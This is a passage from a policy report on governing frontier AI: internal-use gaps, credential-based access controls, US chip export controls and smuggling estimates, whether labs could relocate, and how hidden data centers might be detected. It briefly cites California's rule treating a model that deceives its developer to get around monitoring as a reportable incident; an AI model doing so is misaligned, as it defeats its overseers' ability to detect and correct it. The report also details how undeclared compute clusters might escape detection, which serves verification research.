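Lutnick's order left American employees of Anthropic free to use both models inside the company. Even a carefully written rule on release leaves internal use uncovered, because a company can finish a model and use it for months before offering it to anyone. During that time the model can help design its successor, a thief can steal its weights, or an employee can misuse it. It might also act in ways its developers didn't intend. A test in the last 30 days before release comes too late to prevent any of this, and a company that never plans a release has no deadline for testing.

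Other rules can cover these models. The 2023 order required reports about training, whether or not the company intended to sell the model. California requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. The June 2026 order lets developers voluntarily request an assessment of a model still under development.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, control their models' access to other computer systems, and accept independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding," but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

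### Access by identity and purpose

Rules on use try to separate good users from bad ones instead of restricting the model for everyone. Most safeguards do this by examining what a user writes. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that this can't work for many technical questions, because the same words may come from a researcher or an attacker. A user can also lie about the purpose, or split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. For example, someone who wants to make a virus harder for the immune system to recognize might ask which of its surface proteins human antibodies detect.

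Wybitul proposes using information that is harder to fake. As the model begins to answer, a classifier flags answers in high-risk categories, such as advanced virology or cybersecurity, and the system then checks whether the user has the right credentials. In the simplest version, everyday questions need no credentials, while high-risk ones need a work email address and confirmation from the user's institution. The system refuses clearly harmful requests from everyone. In borderline cases it answers but keeps a record for later review.

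The classifier could be a separate program, like the ones Anthropic uses. Wybitul also suggests building it into the model. During training, a small part of the network would learn only from examples in a risky field, so that knowledge of the field would collect there. The model would have to activate that part to answer a question about virology, and the activation would trigger the credential check. Researchers have trained such compartments in small models, but nobody knows yet whether the method works in large ones.

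The request at the center of the Fable dispute makes a good test. Suppose a user uploads the code of a program that hospitals use and asks the model to find and fix any flaws. Both an engineer at the company that makes the program and an attacker with a copy of the code would ask this. The answer helps the attacker as well as the engineer, because a fix shows where the flaw is, and hospitals that haven't installed it remain vulnerable.

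Suppose a model receives 100,000 identical requests for help finding software flaws, 99,900 from defenders and 100 from attackers. A filter that reads only the request must answer all of them or refuse all of them. Suppose a credential check instead accepts 90 percent of the defenders and, because of stolen accounts and dishonest employees, 5 percent of the attackers. The model then helps 89,910 defenders and 5 attackers. It refuses 95 attackers and 9,990 defenders, about 105 defenders for each attacker. These numbers are invented, but they show how the check can be far better than a filter and still exclude many honest people. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much damage each attacker would do and how many flaws the excluded defenders would have fixed.

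The excluded defenders would mostly be people with no institutional affiliation, such as freelancers, students and volunteers who maintain free software. Otto, the reporter who found a critical flaw in a website plugin, would probably have been one of them. Wybitul acknowledges that the system would create unequal access, threaten privacy and sometimes block harmless questions. An affiliation is also only indirect evidence of purpose, since a security company's employee can still sell a flaw to criminals. Nationality, which Lutnick's order used, is much worse evidence, since most foreign users are not attackers and some attackers are American.

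Companies already practice a simple form of access control. Anthropic's September 2026 release again offered a Fable model to everyone and a Mythos model only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. The company had also begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, a change that it said hurt its relations with customers. A company can vet a few hundred organizations by hand, but checking millions of individuals would require something more like banks' identity checks.

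All of this depends on the company running the model on its own servers, where it can check a question before the user gets an answer. Someone who downloads published weights can run the model without the check. Building the classifier into the network wouldn't help, because the classifier only flags risky questions. Separate software has to block the answer, and the computer's owner can delete that software. A developer could remove the risky part of the network before publishing the weights, but honest researchers would lose that ability too, and someone with suitable data could train it back in. For open-weight models, the decision to control is therefore whether to publish the weights, because a rule on use takes effect only after that decision has been made.

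## Where restricted development goes

When a rule restricts AI development, some of the work stops and some continues in another form. A developer may lawfully move the work to a place with weaker rules (relocation). Smugglers may get controlled chips or services to a user whom the law excludes (diversion). A company may finish a model and keep it for its own staff. A government may also hide a program from states that an agreement entitles to know about it.

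| Response | Rule most likely to provoke it | What an authority can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation | A limit on training or building that applies in only one place | The move, the company's accounts and its sales; the work itself only if the host country or a license condition allows it |
| Diversion | A ban on supplying certain users | Factory and shipping records up to the point where the chips leave their declared route; offers to resell them |
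| Work kept inside a company | A rule that takes effect at release | Chips, power use and staff; the model's abilities only if the law requires reports |
| Secret state program | An international agreement that limits what states may build | Chip purchases, construction and power use; leaks from staff |

A change in the law can turn relocation into diversion. For years, Chinese companies relocated their work by renting American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) described in April as generally permitted. An American rule of November 19, 2026 requires a license for large rentals of this kind and gives existing data centers 90 days to get one. Large rentals that continue without a license after that become diversion.

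### The chip controls on China

The American controls on AI chips provide the most evidence about these responses. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licenses to send China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, both military and civilian. The rules have changed often since 2022.

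| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Tighter limits cover slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply; Chinese-headquartered companies soon need a license wherever they operate |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April–July 2025 | The Trump administration blocks the H20, a slower chip made for China, then allows it again; in May it announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule |
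| January 2026 | Officials begin to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case |
| May 2026 | Officials confirm that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still need licenses |
| November 2026 | Large rentals to Chinese companies outside China come under license |

The May 2026 guidance addressed a misunderstanding about sales of advanced chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that when officials stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, some companies concluded that they could sell to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, although those sales had been restricted since 2023. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* reported a claim that Chinese companies had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips this way. The guidance still let legitimate data centers keep operating (Bureau of Industry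 and Security, 2026).

Chips shipped to China itself still fall under the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It sets performance limits that Nvidia's H200 meets and its newer Blackwell chips exceed. Officials normally refuse licenses for chips above the limits. For chips within them, an exporter must show that the sale won't delay American orders and that China will get no more than half as many of the chips as American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment, and the exporter must list any remote users in China and several other countries.

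### Estimates of smuggling

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000 (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). Some of the evidence came from 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, where the stock sellers described implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

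Epoch AI extended the estimate to the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute. If someone could assemble all those chips in one place, the chips would be enough for two training runs of 10^27 FLOP at once.

Epoch reached this figure by two methods. One starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, but investigators also miss many shipments. If, for illustration, 150,000 of them arrived, a detection rate of 80 percent would put the true total at about 190,000. At 25 percent, Epoch's median assumption, the total would be 600,000, and at 10 percent it would be 1.5 million. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate,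 which nobody has measured. Epoch based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The other calculation multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. It gives a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both calculations draw on some of the same press investigations. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a later figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At Epoch's rule of thumb of 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that would be about 1.1 million H100s.

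The controls made smuggling profitable even while Nvidia could sell the H20 lawfully. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s at about $82,000 each. The servers in the largest smuggling case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent from the manufacturer. Epoch says resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times as high, or $27,000 to $36,000. Smuggled chips therefore provided the same arithmetic capacity for less than half the price of lawful H20s. The H20 was better value for running finished models, because Nvidia had slowed its arithmetic but kept its fast memory.

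### The court cases

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent most of them on to China. The original indictment traces only $510 million worth to China. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that in December 2026, prosecutors added to the case a Chinese businessman who allegedly worked on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

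According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors say a businessman used his own companies to hide who was ordering the servers, and that some customers had ties to the Chinese military. They also say the scheme passed American inspections by displaying replica servers after the real ones had left, which would mean the inspectors counted the servers without running anything on them.

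No court has ruled on these allegations. Epoch also counted the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases separately. The new indictment connects them, so if they involve some of the same servers, Epoch's tally of missing chips is too high. By contrast, a plea deal in the case of a company called Hao Global covers 1,776 chips.

Other routes begin with sales inside the United States, which need no export license. According to a CBS News investigation described in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), Chinese-owned companies in the United States have bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal agents arrested a California technology company's owner, who is accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers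 to China.

Diverted chips leave evidence both where they go missing and where they end up. Nvidia knew Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 processors but could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. In China, where reselling the chips is legal, dealers advertise them. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and trade data to identify universities and research institutes that likely acquired restricted chips directly. But such evidence usually appears after the chips have arrived, and it reveals little about how buyers use them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without better information about customers, the American government can't know how China uses its compute.

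### Training in third countries

For users who could not import chips, renting access to them through the cloud was easier than smuggling them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) called this remote access a path of least resistance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives this as the reason for the November rule.

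Under that rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned and meets certain conditions.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, these could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in

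4 × 10^24 ÷ (760 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about five months.

A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to train a useful model, but not a frontier one. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among data centers that work as one, because the rule counts their chips together.

SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, and expects that Chinese labs may train models at home and run them abroad. That would undo one benefit of the earlier arrangement, which is that a data center in Malaysia keeps records of its customers and the United States can threaten to cut off its supply of chips. The United States has no comparable leverage over a data center in China. The rule may therefore reduce Chinese training overall while making the rest harder to see. After less than a month, it is too early to tell how large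 either effect will be.

### China's own chips

Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. The article puts the remaining technical lag of Chinese data center chips at five to ten years. Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia in total computing power in China, partly because each of Nvidia's H20 chips does only about a seventh as much arithmetic as an H100.

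The partial reopening in January 2026 tested whether China would return to American chips. The Institute for Progress estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the new policy could allow sales of up to a million chips, more than Epoch's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. An American enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, about ten Chinese companies had American licenses but no chips, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). In July, another official described shipments as "very few," despite about $10 billion in approved licenses, according to a CNBC report cited by AlgeriaTech.

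Beijing caused much of the delay. Lawfare reports that, to create demand for Chinese semiconductors, Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying the H200, although it was better than the domestic chips they could get.

### What the controls slowed and what they displaced

The controls have probably kept China's supply of compute well below what it would have been. If smuggled chips make up a third of the total, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, around a tenth of the world's supply. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI alone is 1.7 million. All the smuggled chips combined provide about as much compute as one American lab, xAI, had at the time. American companies would have outspent Chinese ones even without controls, so the controls don't explain the whole gap. But the high price of legal compute in China shows that they had a real effect.

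Their effect on models is less clear, since the best Chinese models were close behind the American ones in early 2025. More compute might have put them ahead, or it might have made little difference to companies that were already learning to train efficiently.

Critics argue that the controls did too much harm. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in 2025, says that they cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars, led China to restrict exports of critical minerals, and prevented the two countries from cooperating on AI safety. It also says that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. The essay doesn't explain its estimate of the industry's losses. If prosecutors prove the December indictment, it would show that some restricted chips went to customers with military ties, though those customers may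 not be the leading AI developers. The objection about safety cooperation is stronger, because a government trying to hold back a rival's AI industry will struggle to persuade that rival to open its data centers to inspectors.

Some of what looks like displacement would have happened anyway. China created a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. The United States also put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, which gave the company its own reason to replace American suppliers. Beijing's lack of interest in the H200 suggests that relaxing the controls now won't reverse China's effort to replace American chips. But four years of changing restrictions may be why Beijing no longer wants to depend on those chips, so its lack of interest doesn't show that the controls were irrelevant.

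Smuggling is different. Nobody would pay double for a server they could order from the manufacturer, so the controls created nearly all of it.

### Encryption in the 1990s

An earlier American control did push development abroad. Until 1996, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. From 1992, companies could easily export ordinary software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38.

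Netscape therefore offered a strong version of its web browser to Americans and a weak one to everyone else. In 1995, a French researcher broke the weak version's encryption on one message in eight days, using idle time on about 120 computers. Foreign banks and online shops had good reason to buy something better, and foreign programmers supplied it. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in late 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong methods.

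American companies moved some of their work abroad too. In 1999, RSA Data Security opened a subsidiary in Australia, where two local programmers had already written widely used encryption software. Publishers could also export source code printed in books. Volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of PGP, an encryption program, and turned it back into working software.

The count undermined the case for the controls, because foreign buyers who wanted strong encryption could get it elsewhere. It doesn't prove that the controls caused this growth. Other countries had good mathematicians and would have made encryption products anyway, and one of the count's authors worked for a company that sold them.

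In January 2000, the Clinton administration let companies export most retail encryption products of any strength after a single government review, except to a few embargoed countries. The administration was under pressure because software companies were losing sales, online commerce needed secure payments, and a bill to lift the controls had more than 250 sponsors in the House. A federal appeals panel had also ruled in 1999 that restrictions on publishing encryption source code violated freedom of speech, though the court later agreed to rehear the case. Officials gave up much of their power to refuse sales, but they kept the review and some reporting after export, so they still learned what companies were selling.

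The comparison with AI is closest for algorithms and weights, which can also cross a border in a file. It is weaker for frontier training, because a frontier lab would need hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, while RSA needed a few skilled programmers and ordinary computers in Australia.

### Could a frontier lab leave?

Koonin argues that no jurisdiction acting alone can limit which AI capabilities exist, partly because anyone can buy compute. If compute were that easy to get, a frontier lab could escape a strict law by moving to another country, but moving would be very difficult for a company based in the United States.

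Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* examines how the US government could stop a frontier AI company from moving abroad. Taking chips out of the country counts as exporting them, and the president can tighten export controls without asking Congress. Under emergency economic powers, he could also freeze assets and block payments to foreign partners. The company couldn't smuggle its hardware out, because smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time and it would need millions.

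A lab that moved abroad without its chips would have trouble replacing them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply much of the labs' compute, have almost all of their AI data centers in the United States, according to Redwood. The lab would need new chips from manufacturers that depend on American equipment and software, and enough electricity to run them. At 1 to 1.4 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, OpenAI's capacity requires roughly 2 gigawatts, about 40 percent of New York City's average consumption.

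Money would be another obstacle. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* cited figures from the data company Crunchbase showing American venture capital investment of $340 billion in 2025, compared with $58 billion in Europe. A lab under American sanctions would also lose access to nearly every major international bank. Staff could move more easily, because they can join a foreign company one at a time and take their knowledge with them, but they would have to leave the weights and code behind.

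A lab that moved abroad to avoid a rule on sales would still face that rule whenever it sold to customers in the country it left. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it has its headquarters. The lab could escape a limit on training by moving, but only if it stopped depending on suppliers that its original country controls.

Redwood's argument depends on the president wanting the company to stay. It is weaker for a state government, which can't stop a company from moving to the next state, or for a small country with little control over chips or finance. Redwood also concedes that it is hard to find good figures on where each lab's compute is located. The government would need a new order to stop some transfers, because the November rule removed the Diffusion Rule's special export category for model weights, which officials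 had never enforced.

A lab's threat to leave is also most credible when the rule is very strict. A lab wouldn't give up its data centers to avoid filing a safety report. It might give them up if a government banned its main business, but a government willing to impose that ban would probably be willing to stop the lab from leaving too.

### Data centers that move without the company

A company can stay in the United States and put its next data center somewhere else. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, suggests that technology companies may look to Latin America as American voters of both parties turn against data centers. A local construction ban is the rule most likely to have this effect, because it blocks a building without giving anyone the power to stop the investment from going elsewhere. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, ControlAI,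 which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, objects to data center bans for this reason. It adds that better algorithms will let existing data centers run more powerful models even if nobody builds another.

In November 2026, President Trump proposed barring American companies from building AI data centers abroad (Hale, 2026, *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*). The ban would keep more data centers within reach of American inspectors, but it would also leave foreign customers to foreign builders, over which the United States has less control. The proposal fits awkwardly with the chip rule issued the same month, which makes it easier to send advanced chips to American-owned data centers in Malaysia or Brazil than to locally owned ones. If the ban takes effect and more American towns refuse to host data centers, companies will have fewer places to build lawfully.

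American regulators keep some control over work that moves abroad, because export rules continue to apply to controlled chips after they leave the country. A license could require the chips' owner to report who uses them, but an inspector would need the host government's permission to enter the building that houses them.

### Sites at sea and in orbit

A floating data center would also be subject to the law. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a country has sovereignty over the waters within 12 nautical miles of its coast. Out to 200 nautical miles, it has exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands and commercial installations. On the high seas, a ship is normally subject to the laws of the country where its owner registered it. Shipowners often choose a country with light regulation, and an AI company could do the same.

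The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives jurisdiction over a satellite to the country that registers it, and makes governments responsible for authorizing and supervising what their companies do in space. Moving development to orbit therefore changes its legal oversight less than moving it to another country would.

American export rules would still cover American chips at sea, as they would in orbit, and a company's home government could regulate the company. Regulation would be weak if a ship were registered in a permissive country, had a foreign owner and used chips that no strict government controls. Its owner would still have to generate power on board or bring it in, and would need a data link to deliver results.

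### Models kept inside the company

A rule that takes effect at release gives a company a reason to delay release, or to use its best model only for its own work. Companies also have other reasons to do this, since serving a very large model to the public is expensive, and a model that improves the company's own research may be worth more than the sales it could bring in.

In 2026, Anthropic was already using Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before it announced the model. This wasn't a response to regulation, since no law had stopped the company from offering the model to the public. The June order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 stopped outside use but not development. Anthropic's American employees kept lawful access to both models, while for more than two weeks the public could learn less about them than before.

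California's SB 53 goes furthest in requiring reports about internal use. A large developer must publish a framework that includes how it manages catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. It sends its risk summaries to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

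The law doesn't require a developer to announce that a new internal model exists. The developer must publish a report on a model's abilities and intended uses only when it makes the model available to others. For internal models, the state must therefore rely on the developer's own summary, which will contain little about risks the developer hasn't assessed.

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. But the AI Act's duties depend on putting a model on the market, and the act exempts research and development before that point. Its preamble says some internal uses count as putting a model on the market, such as those essential to a product the company sells. It is much less certain whether using a model only to help researchers build its successor would count. American federal law has no general duty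 to report internal models.

A company's unreleased model is still easier for an authority to find than a smuggled chip, because the company has a known address, declared data centers and hundreds of employees who know about the project. A legislature can require reports when training ends or when staff first use the model, instead of waiting for its release.

### Secret state programs

A limit on private companies gives a government little reason to hide its own work, because it can exempt itself. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If a state restricted companies but continued frontier development in a classified laboratory, other governments would know less about the most advanced work than when companies were selling it.

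An international limit creates a stronger incentive for secrecy, since a state that wanted to exceed it would have to deceive the other members. The state could protect the project with its intelligence services and secrecy laws, as in past secret weapons programs, which no private developer can do. The project would still need chips, electricity and people. China could make many of the chips in its own factories, so they would not appear in foreign sales records. A country without a chip industry would have to import chips or take over companies' existing data centers, and other governments may have records of both.

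## How well hidden AI development could be detected

Someone searching for an undeclared data center can look at buildings from above, check how much electricity they use, trace chips to a buyer, or question people who may have worked there. All four work better on large sites. The table shows roughly what each method could reveal at five sizes, measured in H100-equivalents, if the operator made no special effort to hide the site.

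| Size | Satellites | Power records | Sales records | Informants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Months of construction; large power and cooling equipment | One of a utility's largest customers | A purchase of about $3 billion | Many builders, suppliers and staff |
| 10,000 | Cooling equipment unusual for the building's size | A short list of similar customers | About $300 million | Fewer, but still a sizable group |
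| 1,000 | A building much like a hotel or hospital | Thousands of similar customers | About $30 million | A small staff and some contractors |
| 100 | Nothing distinctive | An unusually steady load | About $3 million | A handful of people |
| 16 | Nothing distinctive | A steady load, if the site has its own meter | About $500,000 | Perhaps one technician |

The table includes the smallest size because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents without registering them. Sixteen H100s running for a year at 40 percent of full speed would do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the training compute of DeepSeek-R1. A site with 100,000 H100s would do 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time, which exceeds the training limits in all four proposed agreements.

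### 100,000 H100-equivalents

A site of this size draws at least 100 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows that an analyst can identify three electrical substations, gas turbines and rows of cooling equipment in images of Colossus, xAI's 200,000-chip data center in Memphis. Epoch AI's method of estimating power from cooling equipment gives 200 to 500 megawatts for the site, compared with a published figure of 300. In spring 2025, photographs taken from an airplane showed 35 turbines there, although xAI's permits covered only 15.

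Satellite images can also contradict a company's claims. In April 2025, the builder of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the frame was still going up in August.

In both cases, though, the analyst already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because the buildings can be too generic to recognize. The images don't show the chips inside either.

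Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a state would find it difficult to hide a site this large, but they can't rule it out. Sales records set a rough upper limit on hidden clusters, since on the order of a million chips have no identifiable owner. The limit is loose, because a million H100-equivalents would be more than half of OpenAI's capacity. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge the seabed an unlikely place to hide such a site, mainly because construction and maintenance would be hard to miss.

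### 10,000 H100-equivalents

At around 10 megawatts, a data center's most recognizable feature is its cooling equipment. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider a row of towers next to such a small building an anomaly worth checking.

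The main evidence cited is a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the method could stop working anywhere in that range. Finding every large site in the sample also doesn't prove that the classifier never misses one. If there had been 30 of them, for example, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10 percent.

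Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below 10,000 H100-equivalents. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Developers may also be able to spread one training run over many sites, so inspectors might have to look for sites much smaller than one that could host the whole run. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend focusing on tracking chips from the factory instead of hoping to find secret buildings.

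Power records would at least produce a short list of sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much around the clock, so someone would still have to find out what each customer was using the power for.

The list of possible locations gets shorter if the hidden site shares a meter with a larger business. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in two years, using a number format that doubles their speed. They would draw 32 megawatts. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough electricity for this to be less than a fifth of their total. All are in heavily documented industries, such as oil refining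 and steel, and inspectors could visit every one.

The two-year limit comes from a formula for the longest training run worth starting. If hardware, algorithms and spending grow at yearly rates g₁, g₂ and g₃, a run longer than

T = 1 ÷ (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

will lose to one that starts later with better chips and methods. Assuming that a treaty slowed this growth to 6, 50 and 3 percent a year, T is about two years. At today's rates it is four and a half months. Someone who started a secret run under a treaty would therefore have much longer to finish it, and inspectors would have longer to find it.

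### 1,000 H100-equivalents

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about four months. It draws a little over a megawatt. Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets can cool it, so from above it looks like any other mid-size commercial building.

Koopmanschap and Barten can only narrow the number of data centers this size or larger to between about 1,325 and 30,000 worldwide. Cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges use similar amounts of electricity just as steadily, so a utility's records wouldn't identify the site without a visit.

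Inspections could be quite effective, however. Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites use at least five times as much electricity as a cluster of 2,048 H100s. If one of them hid such a cluster, 329 randomly chosen inspections a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding it within two years. If inspectors missed the cluster on half their visits to that site, they would need 1,525 inspections a year.

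Sales records are less useful for detecting a project with only a thousand chips. Prosecutors have caught buyers diverting similar quantities, as in the Hao Global case. But a thousand chips are only 0.1% of the roughly one million that nobody can account for, and a sales record may not show where the chips went.

### 100 H100-equivalents

A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container and can be cooled by the kind of packaged air-conditioning unit that 43 percent of American commercial buildings have. Koopmanschap and Barten find no external feature that would distinguish such a site. They expect its power use, about 100 kilowatts, to blend in with that of millions of mid-size businesses.

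That comparison is too pessimistic. Parshall puts the number of American commercial buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts at about 492,000, but few of them use power as steadily as a training cluster does. An analyst can measure steadiness with the load factor, which is average use divided by peak use. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5 because it uses much less electricity at night, while a cluster that trains around the clock stays close to 1.

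In a sample of 796 metered buildings, 6 had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a computer model of the national building stock, 7 or 8 out of 492,000 did. At the sample's rate, the country would have about 3,700 such buildings, some 500 times as many as in the model. American inspectors could visit either number of buildings in a year, but the gap shows how little anyone knows about the ordinary buildings that a hidden cluster would have to resemble.

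### 16 H100-equivalents

With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as twenty average American homes. Parshall therefore considers an ordinary household connection very unlikely, which leaves commercial and industrial customers. About 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts. A cluster with its own meter would stand out among them, as a larger one would, because it runs around the clock.

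Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that there were 4,000 sites using 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility, BC Hydro, cut the theft by more than 80 percent using smart meters, data analysis and field inspections. But it was looking partly for electricity that nobody had paid for, so the same methods might work less well against an AI developer that pays its bills.

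The harder case is again a cluster that shares a meter with a larger business. About 235,000 American sites use at least five times as much electricity as 16 H100s, and Parshall assumes that power data alone would not reveal a cluster at any of them. Inspectors would choose sites at random and hope to find one cluster belonging to the run. The number of inspections they need is

inspections = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d

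where N is the number of possible sites, S is the number that hide part of the run, g is the desired chance of finding at least one, and d is the chance that a visit to the right site succeeds. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, S is 131. With g at 95 percent and d at 1, the formula gives about 5,300 inspections, or 2,650 a year for two years.

| Size of run | Sites with 16 H100s | Inspections a year if every visit succeeds | Inspections a year if half succeed |
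|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 530 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,650 | 5,300 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,100 | 48,200 |

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration carries out about 30,000 workplace inspections a year, so most of these numbers are feasible for an ordinary government agency. Small training runs would require more inspections. By the same formula, repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1 would take five or six sites, and finding one of them would take roughly 50,000 inspections a year.

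Even a 95 percent chance of discovery won't deter everyone. In Parshall's model, a developer cheats if the chance of getting away with it times the gain is greater than the chance of being caught times the penalty. At 95 percent, the developer still cheats if the gain is more than 19 times the penalty. Someone who expects a secret model to decide a contest between great powers might well believe the gain is that large.

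### Why the two studies disagree

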